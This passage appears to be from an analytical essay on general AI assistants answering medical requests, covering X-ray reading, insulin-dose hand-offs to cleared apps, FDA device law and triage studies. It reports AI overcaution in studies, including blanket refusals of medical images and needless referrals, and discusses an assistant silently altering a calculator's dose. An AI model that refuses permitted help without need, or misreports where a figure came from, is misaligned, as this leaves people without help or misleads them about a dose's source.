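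Companies' chatbots have differed in whether they try to read medical images. For *An Exploratory Study* (2026), Yudovich, Mainer and colleagues submitted 16 urology images to four consumer chatbots in May 2025. Gemini declined all 16 and Copilot declined four. ChatGPT and Grok answered every one, so a patient refused by Gemini could have gotten an answer from either of them. All the refusals were content-policy messages, so they are not evidence of whether the models could have read the images.

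Warnings were just as uneven. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* tested models with the question "What does my chest X-ray mean?" on 500 films, half of them showing pneumonia. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to 68.8% of its answers, while GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet added none. The Gemini figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's overall rate of 1.05% for images in 2025, so the overall rate probably overstates how far warnings had disappeared. The paper also did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though such advice may help a patient more than a statement that the model is an AI.

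### Reading the report instead of the pixels

The FDA's January 2026 guidance loosened the rules for some software that works from a radiologist's words. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and Harvard Medical School, identifies two uses for which he thinks the guidance reverses the FDA's 2022 position.

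One is software that takes a radiologist's findings and drafts a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation, for a professional to review and finalise. The FDA would previously have regulated it because of that recommendation, even though, as Lotter points out, it works from text rather than "the image pixels". He thinks the change could allow many uses of language models. The other is the longer-term cardiovascular risk prediction discussed earlier, which involves no image.

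Lotter expects little change for traditional imaging AI, because software that analyses images directly stays regulated. In the FDA's own example, the summarising software loses the new leniency if it also analyses the scan to produce the findings. He also warns that a language model could make a wrong recommendation that the professional fails to catch.

Both uses assume a professional who reviews the output, so neither covers a patient who pastes a report into a chat. The distinction between text and images is still a good guide to what a general assistant can safely do. A radiologist has already interpreted the images behind a report, so the model only has to explain the text correctly. The user can compare that explanation with the report or show both to a doctor, but has nothing to compare with a model's reading of an image.

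Models are also better at reading text than images. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) tested how well five open models identified 18 kinds of finding in 1,000 written CT reports. They scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one of the MRI image tests, the best of the five scored 0.82. Identifying a finding is easier than explaining what it means for a particular patient, so these scores don't show how well the models would answer a question such as "is this serious?"

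### Answering the X-ray request

A user who asks about a chest X-ray cannot access a regulated tool to read it, so the assistant has to respond in another way. It should ask about symptoms before it discusses the image, because severe breathlessness or chest pain needs an ambulance whatever the X-ray shows.

The assistant should then ask for the written report. A radiologist has usually read the images or soon will, and the patient may have access to the report before anyone explains it. According to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026), patients now see nearly half of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan does. Once the user pastes in the text, the assistant can explain every term, point out the radiologist's recommendations and help write questions for the appointment.

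If there is no report yet, the assistant should say who can supply one and how to ask. "Call the clinic that ordered the X-ray and ask whether a radiologist has read it" is more useful than "consult a professional". Someone who had the X-ray taken abroad, or at a clinic with no radiologist, could pay a human radiologist to read it remotely. Meanwhile, the assistant can explain what a chest X-ray can and can't show.

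The assistant should not give an all-clear. It should say that it can't reliably tell whether the film is normal, and keep to that answer if the user asks, "but does it look okay to you?" If it thinks it sees an emergency such as a collapsed lung, however, it could say that a doctor needs to look at something on the film today, and that it may well be mistaken. Saying nothing about a suspected collapsed lung would withhold a warning that might be right 42% of the time. The warning would still be a device-like answer, and an imperfect one, but an unnecessary trip to have an X-ray checked does much less harm than a night at home with a collapsed lung.

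## Handing off to a specialist tool

Patients can't get the software that reads chest X-rays, but people with type 1 diabetes can download T1D1, an app that calculates insulin doses. If someone asks a general assistant for a dose, the assistant could send them to the app. A correct calculation doesn't guarantee a safer dose, because the hand-off can fail before or after the app does the calculation.

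### Seven links in a chain

The table follows a request for a meal dose from the first message to the reply.

| Link | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | The assistant recognises that the request needs a dose calculator | It does the sum itself, with a ratio it made up |
| Choose | It picks a calculator for meal doses | It picks UpDoc, which adjusts basal insulin |
| Check the user | It makes sure that the person fits the tool's labelling | It sends someone with type 2 diabetes to T1D1 |
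| Extract | It takes the carbohydrate, glucose reading and recent doses from the chat | It uses last night's reading |
| Confirm | The user checks the figures | The user taps "yes" without reading them |
| Call | The tool receives the figures in the right units and returns a result | The tool returns an error and the assistant fills in a number |
| Report | The assistant passes on the result and any warning unchanged | It drops the warning about a recent injection |

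Small failure rates add up. If each link worked 98% of the time and the failures were independent, the whole chain would work about 87% of the time:

*0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87*

The real figure could be better, because confirmation is meant to catch earlier mistakes. A user who sees "glucose 240" can correct it to 140. But a list of values doesn't show the user that T1D1 is the wrong app for type 2 diabetes, so the assistant has to check eligibility separately.

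Reporting the result unchanged can be hard when a different number might be safer. In the earlier example, T1D1 would calculate a dose of 8 units although 1 unit was still active from a previous injection. If the assistant silently subtracted that unit and reported 7, the dose might be safer, but the user would wrongly believe that 7 came from the cleared app. The assistant should report the 8 units, repeat the app's warning and explain, as its own comment, that the app has not subtracted the active unit.

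### Deciding to call a tool

Language models have often chosen badly between calling a tool, asking for missing information and saying that they can't help. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tested this choice with 3,652 questions, each with a list of tools that was sometimes empty. The model could also answer directly, but every question needed a tool, so any direct answer was made up.

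Many of the mismatches were subtle. For example, a model might have a tool for looking up student records when the user wanted grades. Similarly, a basal insulin calculator is related to what someone calculating a meal dose needs, but it is the wrong tool.

On a sample of 300 questions, GPT-4o chose the right action 61.3% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 64.3%. When GPT-4o had no tools, it still tried to call one 26% of the time, though the sample had only 18 such questions. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model that took the full test, did so 67% of the time. Models also made up missing details instead of asking for them, which for an insulin question could mean inventing a glucose reading.

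Training helped, but it could make a model too cautious. Ross and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on examples that included questions it should not answer with a tool, and its rate of correct choices rose from 49.1% to 68.2%. But on a separate test where a tool call was always right, its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 57.5%. Preference training, which shows a model a good and a bad response to the same question, gave 70.0% on the main test and 62.5% on the other. A provider that trains an assistant to avoid unsuitable calculators also needs to check that it still uses suitable ones.

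These models are all old. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) applied the benchmark to two newer, small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to study how signals inside a model early in its response correspond to the action it later chooses. If the choice forms that early, telling a model to think longer may do little to correct a wrong one.

*When2Call* also excludes questions that a model could in principle answer without a tool, including calculations. These are the requests that matter most for insulin. A general assistant can work out a meal dose by itself, so it has to decide whether a calculator would do it better.

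### Medical calculation with and without a calculator

In *MedCalc-Bench* (2024), the best-known test of medical calculation, a model reads a patient's notes and must calculate the result of one of 55 medical calculators. Its error categories include not knowing the formula, taking the wrong value from the notes and getting the arithmetic wrong. GPT-4 originally scored about 51%.

Some of the errors were in the benchmark, whose reference answers were based on patient data that GPT-4 had extracted. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues ran five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro on each question and generally accepted a new answer if at least four agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to compute. Doctors then recalculated 50 of the most disputed answers and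 agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and the original in 10.

Four leading models from February 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the benchmark's original answers, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected ones. For 66 questions, the corrected answer was that nobody could calculate a result. One of the original answers applied a sodium correction for high glucose to a patient whose glucose was low, which was the wrong formula even if the arithmetic was correct.

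*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) reports more than 20 errors in the calculators' code. A spelling mistake removed the points for liver disease from a risk score. A calculator that converts opioid doses to their morphine equivalent multiplied fentanyl patch doses by 0.13 instead of the current US factor of 2.4, understating the result about 18-fold. Because these calculators are deterministic, they make the same mistake every time.

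#### What a formula or a calculator adds

Krohn-Grimberghe then added the relevant formula and scoring rules to each question. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes a study by Goodell and colleagues (2025) that went further and gave models calculators built for each task. Both changes made a large difference.

| Study | Model | Help provided | Correct without help | Correct with help |
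|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krohn-Grimberghe | GLM-4.6V | Formula | 51.9% | 81.5% |
| Krohn-Grimberghe | GLM-4.7, on 275 questions | Formula | 36.0% | 85.5% |
| Goodell and colleagues | LLaMA-based agents | Calculators | 12% | 84% |
| Goodell and colleagues | GPT-based agents | Calculators | 36% | 95.2% |

In Goodell and colleagues' study, giving the model calculators also worked better than letting it look up information or write its own code. The review concludes that validated tools should do exact calculations while language models "route, explain, and contextualize". Even so, the GPT-based agents got about one answer in 21 wrong.

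A stronger model may need less help. Krohn-Grimberghe estimated that GPT-5.2, with the formulas, web search and other tools, would get 95% to 97% of the questions right. GPT-5.2 took only the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V had failed, so the estimate assumes that it would have answered the rest correctly.

The gain for a meal dose is probably smaller than in the table. Much of the difficulty in the benchmark was remembering complicated formulas, and the insulin formula fits on one line. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes only three to five percentage points of the errors to extracting the wrong values. That share could be much larger for insulin, because the benchmark's notes state the figures, whereas an assistant given a photograph of dinner has to estimate the carbohydrate.

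A specialist tool may not be regulated. *AgentMD* used language models to write more than 2,000 medical calculators from published abstracts. A sample of 100 passed 91.6% of unit tests, which check code against known results. These calculators are useful for research, but an assistant shouldn't present them to patients as equivalent to cleared devices.

#### Vague requests

Real users rarely name the calculator they need. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 118 vague requests of the kind a doctor might make, such as asking how risky a patient's condition was. The models had to choose the right calculators, find the data in a hospital database and compute the results. They could search the web and run Python code but had no ready-made calculators.

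| Model | Right calculators chosen | Needed data found | Results correct | Python runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 71% | 34% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 53% | 27% | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 55% | 26% | 0.7 |
| CalcMate-30B | 66% | 75% | 20% | 8.2 |

Most models avoided running code and relied on memory. Zhu and colleagues trained their own model, CalcMate, to use tools far more often. CalcMate was better than Claude Opus 4.5 at finding the data but got fewer results right. More tool calls don't help much if the model misunderstands the rule it is applying.

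These tasks were harder than calculating a meal dose because they involved hospital records and often several calculators. The models are about a year old, and current ones would probably do better. The results still show how errors build up from step to step. Claude Opus 4.5 chose about two-thirds of the right calculators and found about 70% of the data, but only a third of its results were correct.

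### Choosing the response with the lowest expected loss

A hand-off can be the best available response even if it is imperfect. Research on "learning to defer" studies when a model should pass a case to a person or another system. Its basic rule is to choose the response with the lowest expected loss, which is the average harm of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Take someone who qualifies for T1D1 and asks a chatbot for a dose at dinner. Count a seriously wrong dose as a loss of 100 and a safe one as 0. The following probabilities are invented for illustration:

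- The assistant's own answer is seriously wrong 4% of the time.
- A dose from T1D1 is seriously wrong 1% of the time.
- A person who guesses alone is seriously wrong 10% of the time.
- Of the people the assistant sends to T1D1, 20% give up and guess.

Suppose that people also guess if the assistant declines. The expected losses are then:

*Answer: 0.04 × 100 = 4*

*Hand off: (0.8 × 0.01 × 100) + (0.2 × 0.10 × 100) = 0.8 + 2 = 2.8*

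*Decline: 0.10 × 100 = 10*

Handing off is the best option here, even though most of its expected loss comes from people who never get a dose from the app. If more than a third of the people sent to the app gave up before getting a dose, answering would be better. Other changes can also alter which option is best.

| What changes | Answer | Hand off | Decline | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
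| Nothing | 4 | 2.8 | 10 | Hand off |
| Half the users give up on the app | 4 | 5.5 | 10 | Answer |
| The assistant's error rate falls to 2% | 2 | 2.8 | 10 | Answer |
| The app's error rate rises to 3% | 4 | 4.4 | 10 | Answer |
| The user has no settings, and the assistant's error rate rises to 15% | 15 | 10 | 10 | Decline |

The app could plausibly have a 3% error rate even if its code is flawless. Suppose that three-quarters of the assistant's serious errors came from wrong carbohydrate estimates. If users typed the same estimates into T1D1, the app would repeat those errors and avoid only the other quarter. Fewer than one user in seven would then have to give up for handing off to be better than answering.

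In the last row, the hand-off fails because T1D1 needs the missing settings. Handing off and declining have the same expected loss, but declining doesn't waste the user's time on an app they can't use. A referral might do better than either if it got the user those settings.

The assistant can also reduce the loss by asking questions before it chooses between answering and handing off. Asking for the weight of the pasta could improve both its own answer and the app's. Asking whether the user already has a dose calculator could make them less likely to abandon the handoff, since someone with T1D1 on their phone only has to open it.

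The rule doesn't specify whose losses to count. A user harmed by a dose that a chatbot recommended may sue its provider, but a user who is sent to an app, gives up on it and guesses badly probably won't. A provider that counted only its own losses would therefore hand off too often. It would also need to count the losses of users who gave up, and to estimate how many there were by asking a sample of the users it handed off whether they got a dose from the app.

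### Three ways to connect an assistant to a device

The assistant could link the user to the device or call it inside the chat, or a device that contains a language model could replace the assistant for this task. The table's legal entries are inferences from current US rules.

| | Link to the tool | Call inside the chat | Device containing a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The user opens T1D1 and types in the figures | The assistant sends the figures to a calculator and relays the dose | UpDoc |
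| Who is accountable? | The app's maker for the calculation, the assistant's provider for the recommendation | The calculator's maker and the assistant's provider, depending on where the error occurred | Mainly the device's maker |
| Does clearance cover the result? | Yes, if the user follows the labelling | Unclear unless the FDA reviewed the connection | Yes, within the cleared use |
| Does the assistant become part of a device? | Probably not | Possibly | The language model is already part of the product |

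#### A link

A link keeps the two products separate, so the user enters figures on the app's own screen and sees its warnings. The assistant's provider is still responsible for a bad recommendation, such as sending someone with type 2 diabetes to T1D1, an app for type 1 diabetes. The main disadvantage is that users may give up, because at dinner they may have to install an app, find their settings and type everything again.

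#### A call inside the chat

Calling the calculator inside the chat would reduce abandonment but raise harder legal problems. The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) covers products that combine a device function with other functions. The FDA doesn't review the other functions merely because they are in the same product, but it may assess whether they make the device function less safe. Under the guidance, makers should consider whether another function supplies data for a critical calculation and whether the two functions share a screen. Both are true of a chatbot that sends a glucose reading to a dose calculator and displays the result.

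The guidance concerns a single product, though, and an assistant and another company's calculator may be two products. As an example, the FDA says it doesn't regulate a general-purpose computing platform but may assess the platform's effect on a medical app. ChatGPT would select which figures from the conversation to send to the calculator, whereas a phone passes on whatever the user types, so OpenAI could argue only weakly that ChatGPT is a platform in the same sense as a phone.

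The legal definition of a device also includes "any component, part, or accessory". A provider that designed a connection specifically to send patient data to a dose calculator might therefore have made part of a device, even if the rest of its assistant was not one. Advertising the connection for insulin dosing would strengthen this argument by making intended use easier to show.

FDA clearance of a tool wouldn't automatically cover its connection to an assistant. When the FDA clears one function of a product, its decision applies only to that function. The agency also recommends keeping the device function as separate as possible from the others, in both design and code. Suppose the FDA had cleared a calculator on the assumption that patients type in their own readings. If an assistant extracted the readings instead, the arithmetic would be the same, but nobody would have reviewed the extraction,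 which is the step most likely to go wrong.

Commercial chatbots that calculate doses by themselves are currently outside the FDA's purview, but a provider that connected its chatbot to a cleared calculator might bring part of the chatbot under device law. This creates a bad incentive, because the more careful design could carry more legal risk. Enforcing device law against chatbots that give doses would remove some of the legal advantage of leaving out the cleared calculator. *A future role for health applications of large language models* (2024) argues for enforcing existing rules against language model applications with a medical purpose, which it says are on sale despite unaddressed risks.

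#### Agents and device law

An assistant that chooses and calls tools is a simple agent, and medical device law does not suit agents well. Freyer, Jayabalan and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare*, argue that regulation must stop treating devices as static products. As TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025) summarises their reasoning, current rules suit narrow products that stay the same after launch and keep a human in charge, while an agent can do many kinds of task and change how it does them.

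Their proposals range from modest to radical. Regulators could extend enforcement discretion, classify some systems with a medical purpose as non-devices, or create voluntary routes to market with continuous monitoring. The team considers this last option the most realistic. In the long term, regulators might treat agents like trainee doctors, giving them more independence as they prove competent. For insulin, an agent might start by collecting readings and only later be allowed to send them to a calculator without confirmation.

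Freyer, Mathias and colleagues (2026), in *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units*, examine a more extreme case, a system that coordinates both medical devices and ordinary software across a whole unit. They conclude that current rules provide no way to assign such a system a risk class, and suggest approving its medical components separately while also regulating how the system combines them. The same approach would work for a chatbot that calls one calculator, which is a much simpler system. The FDA could clear the calculator once and then review its connection to each assistant.

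A manufacturer is liable for defects in its product, while manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians can each be liable for their own negligence. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that rebrands a high-risk AI system or changes its intended purpose can take on the legal duties of its provider. An assistant that presented a dose from a calculator as its own might therefore expose its provider to more responsibility than one that named the calculator.

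*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* notes that logs of tool calls make a system easier to audit. Logs would also help to settle disputes about errors. If a user typed 140, the assistant sent 240 and the dose calculator returned the correct dose for 240, a log would show that the assistant made the error. Without a log, the user might know only that the dose was too high.

The FDA hasn't settled how to treat tool use. Arnold & Porter notes that the agency is asking whether AI agents need extra oversight when they call external tools, act in several steps and leave less room for human review.

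#### A device that contains the language model

If the language model is inside the device, one company can test the whole system and take responsibility for it. UpDoc's clinician-set plan determines who the user is and which rule applies, so the language model has fewer chances to choose wrongly. Digital Health Insights reports a law firm's view that such a product seems easier to validate when the conversation is kept separate from the software that makes the clinical decision.

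A device maker that uses another company's model may not know how it works or when it will change. Arnold & Porter describes a possible solution from the FDA's 2026 discussion paper. Model developers could give the FDA confidential information about a model, and device makers could refer to that information in their own applications. OpenAI or Anthropic could then support a cleared insulin product without revealing trade secrets to its maker.

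The drawback of this design is that it makes the product narrow. The product can't answer questions from the general assistant's users unless they already have access to it, so the assistant would usually still have to link them to it.

For now, a link is the safest legal choice for a public assistant. A good compromise would be a link that fills in the calculator's figures and requires the user to confirm them on the calculator's own screen. Users would type less and still see the maker's warnings with the result. The maker would need to test this feature, because people may approve a prefilled number without checking it.

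### What clearance proves

Handing off a request makes sense only if the regulated tool gives a safer result. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, most AI devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which doesn't normally require a trial showing that patients do better. Neither UpDoc nor T1D1 needed such a trial for clearance, and many other cleared devices have none.

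A trial of an older product provides some support for a newer one shown to be equivalent, but less with each further comparison. UpDoc is one comparison away from d-Nav, the product patients used in the Lancet trial. A later product shown to be equivalent to UpDoc would be two comparisons away.

The lack of a trial matters more for some functions than for others. Testing the code should be enough for a calculator that applies an established formula to figures the user enters. A product that extracts those figures from speech is less predictable, so good results with d-Nav's keypad are weaker evidence that such a product works.

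Clearance also means that the FDA has reviewed what the product is for and who should use it, and that its maker must report serious problems. Errors like those in *MedCalc-Bench* can still get into a cleared calculator, but the maker is legally required to investigate complaints, and correcting a calculation fixes it for everyone. The provider of a general assistant can change the underlying model at any time, so earlier test results may not apply to its current answers.

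A fair comparison would give the same meals, readings and settings to people using an assistant and people using a cleared calculator, and count seriously wrong doses. It would have to include everyone assigned to the calculator, even those who never managed to open it. Until someone runs that comparison, clearance is a good reason to prefer a calculator when the two seem equally accurate, but a known weakness, such as the way T1D1 handles active insulin, still matters.

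## Referring or declining

Some people have no regulated tool they can use. Someone without insulin settings from a clinic can't use T1D1, and a patient can't run a hospital's X-ray software. The sixth premise is that an assistant should refer these people or decline their requests, because either is better than answering. Whether that is true depends on what else the reply contains and what the person does after reading it.

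### Four cautious replies

For example, someone diagnosed last week with type 1 diabetes might ask a chatbot for an insulin dose at seven in the evening because they are about to eat pasta with 60 grams of carbohydrate and can't find the sheet with their clinic's settings.

| Reply | Example | What the user gains |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with insulin doses." | Nothing |
| Refusal with useful information | "I can't choose your ratio, but your clinic set one. Look in your discharge letter or patient portal." | A way to find the missing number |
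| Referral with a stated urgency | "Call your diabetes team's out-of-hours line now, before you eat." | Someone to call, and a deadline |
| Answer with a disclaimer | "About 6 units, but I'm not a doctor." | A dose based on a ratio that the chatbot assumed |

The last reply is still an answer. If the clinic had set 1 unit for every 20 grams, the right dose would be 3 units, and the user wouldn't learn that from the disclaimer.

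Referrals also vary in urgency, and "see a doctor" alone could mean tonight or next month. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) distinguish between advice to see a professional if symptoms persist, to see one anyway, and to go urgently.

### What people do with an answer

The best evidence for withholding answers comes from a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The trial included 1,298 UK adults, most of whom worked through two of ten everyday medical scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

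Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or trusted sites such as the NHS website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later had a language model play the patient.

| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
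| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly more often than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

The transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. People often left out relevant information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. People also failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but they listed 2.2 conditions on average, and only about a third of those were correct.

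Small differences in wording could greatly change the chatbot's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The control group helps test the sixth premise because its members did roughly what people might do if a chatbot refused to help them. They chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users and were better at naming conditions. On this evidence, a refusal would have done the average participant little harm. But most people in every group chose the wrong level of care, and they tended to underestimate the urgency, so leaving people to search for themselves isn't safe either.

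The trial is limited evidence about current assistants and about doses. The models date from 2024, and the participants weren't ill. The control group could consult a good free website about symptoms, but no website lists the dose a particular person needs for dinner. A referral can also fail for the same reasons as an answer. If a user doesn't mention how suddenly a headache began, the assistant may not tell them to call an ambulance.

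### Whether assistants refer the right people

To refer someone well, an assistant has to judge how urgent the problem is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 patient descriptions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether relatives had played down the symptoms. In each of 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose between home care, a doctor within weeks, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and the emergency department.

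It under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), recommending less urgent care than the doctors who set the correct answers. The responses covered only two conditions. A separate analysis of four textbook emergencies gave a very different result.

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma attack | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) |
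| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by too little insulin, so someone asking a chatbot about insulin might have it. In the cases it got wrong, ChatGPT Health identified "early" or "mild" ketoacidosis but didn't send the patient to the emergency department. Similarly, in an asthma case, it identified a warning sign in the blood results but discounted it because the patient could speak in full sentences.

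It also recommended too much care in 64.8% of responses to problems that needed only home care. In those responses it usually recommended a scheduled doctor's visit, and it never sent the patient to the emergency department.

Fixed safety messages weren't reliable either. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a crisis line number, but it appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. In one case, the patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to the basic description, but in none of the 16 responses after the researchers added normal test results. An assistant that relied on a similar trigger to refer people asking about insulin could fail just as unpredictably.

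OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the triage study's design didn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually unfold and gave a misleading picture of real-world performance. OpenAI also said that the trial by Bean and colleagues had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns, as Riddle (2026) reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*.

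A later experiment supports part of OpenAI's objection. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four emergency descriptions. The models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original exam-style prompt. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's words, the rate was 50% when the models answered in free text and 21% when they had to reply with a single letter.

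All the free-text "misses" had been scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the two symptom-only cases, the models actually told patients to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department under certain conditions. A doctor who reviewed a sample of answers also doubted that the asthma patient needed to go to the emergency department. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show that it is safe, but the results are a good reason not to treat 52% as its failure rate in ordinary conversations.

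About 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient could check or report, such as "go to the emergency department if your glucose is above 250". This is a good way to word a referral, provided the assistant also tells the patient what to do if they can't check.

Performance still varies between newer models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which tested respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. A provider could add a separate emergency check. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested models that assign a probability to each level of urgency. The best one could use a few basic facts and answers about warning signs to decide whether about half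 of users had an emergency, at a 5% error margin. The assistant would need to ask the other half more questions.

### What refusing costs

A person who gets no answer still has to decide what to do. Robert Wachter, a doctor at UC San Francisco, told Riddle that advice from AI tools is much better than nothing and better than "what you would get from your second cousin". He encourages patients to use them, partly because care is hard to afford and to reach. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health chats happen outside clinic hours, which also suggests that many people ask when care is hard to reach.

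Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who researches AI at Harvard, discourages people from using chatbots to triage emergencies but recommends them before and after a doctor's appointment. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists some low-stakes uses, including explaining medical jargon and preparing questions for a visit. An assistant that declines to read an X-ray can still help in these ways.

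Needless referrals are easier to find in the published tests than outright refusals. Reis and colleagues sent 227 real patient questions to four models and found that 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional or said medical advice should come from one. The researchers had judged 77 of the questions to be low-urgency, meaning online advice was enough at first. The models' advice was more urgent for more serious cases, however.

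For Claude Sonnet 4, 89% of answers told the user to see a professional, with no condition attached. That leaves about 25 answers that didn't. Even if all 25 were replies to low-urgency questions, the model still sent people to a professional in at least 52 of the 77 low-urgency cases:

*77 − 25 = 52, and 52 ÷ 77 ≈ 68%*

This is over-referral, not over-refusal, because the model may also have answered the question. The study's scale has no category for refusals. The urology test described earlier measured refusals of images, but other chatbots answered the same requests, so a refusal might only have moved the risk to them.

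An AI symptom-assessment platform reduced users' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health care, according to a study by Cotte and colleagues that Cheng (2026) summarises in 2 Minute Medicine. A general chatbot might not do as well, because a purpose-built platform asks its own questions. But an assistant that refused to discuss symptoms at all would provide none of this benefit.

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

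A provider might prefer to answer with a warning. The sharp fall in disclaimers described earlier is measured from a single 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across all years, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* found disclaimers in 12.6% of answers about mental health but only 2.5% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, the category closest to insulin dosing.

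Other researchers have found far more disclaimers. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a test on children's hip X-rays, GPT-4o included one in 96.9% of answers and Claude in 60%. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found them in 82.8% of text answers about back pain but 28% of answers about images. Disclaimers have not disappeared, and their rate evidently depends on the question, the model version and what the researchers count.

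A disclaimer would be more useful if it appeared mainly on risky answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no relationship between how often DeepSeek R1's answers about an eye emergency included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful, so users of that model couldn't have treated a disclaimer as a sign of danger.

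These four studies counted disclaimers and didn't observe what readers did next. Reis and colleagues cite research showing that warnings can change whether people comply with advice, while Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that patients act on chatbots' medical advice regardless of its quality. A general warning probably does little to help someone about to eat, but a specific one, such as "this assumes you haven't injected in the last four hours", gives them something to check.

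### If AI diagnoses better than doctors

Declining a medical request seems odd if the AI is better at medicine than the doctor it recommends. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents strong evidence that AI can be better. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians, who could use reference materials, worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

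| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage on the hard cases, because specialists would normally handle such patients and the study didn't include any specialists, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out. But their absence explains less of the gap on the more typical cases, where MAI-DxO still led by 33 percentage points.

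MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that question the patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. But according to IT之家, much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and the best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These are general models, so an ordinary chat probably offers some of the same ability.

When MAI-DxO orders a blood test, the simulation returns a result, but a person using an ordinary chat at home can't produce one on request. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that adding test results, vital signs and examination findings raised ChatGPT Health's triage accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%. Real users are also harder to question than simulated ones. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, with the same models, simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and real people about a third of the time.

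Microsoft's simulation also didn't establish whether patients fared better, and a hospital study is still to come, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The simulation tested diagnosis, which is a different task from choosing a dose. The person with the pasta already has a diagnosis but lacks the ratio needed to work out a dose.

The capability objection removes one common reason for declining, that a doctor would know better. If a user can supply full records and recent test results, refusing to discuss likely diagnoses may deny them the best opinion they can get. But however good the model is, it should still refer users who need a clinic to examine them, run tests or prescribe, or an ambulance crew to treat someone who has collapsed.

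The sixth premise is therefore true of only some requests and replies. Referring is better than answering when the assistant would have to invent a missing ratio or give an all-clear on a chest X-ray. A bare refusal is rarely the best reply, because the assistant can nearly always add something useful at no risk, and in an emergency that addition may keep the person safe.

### A low reading and a request for a dose

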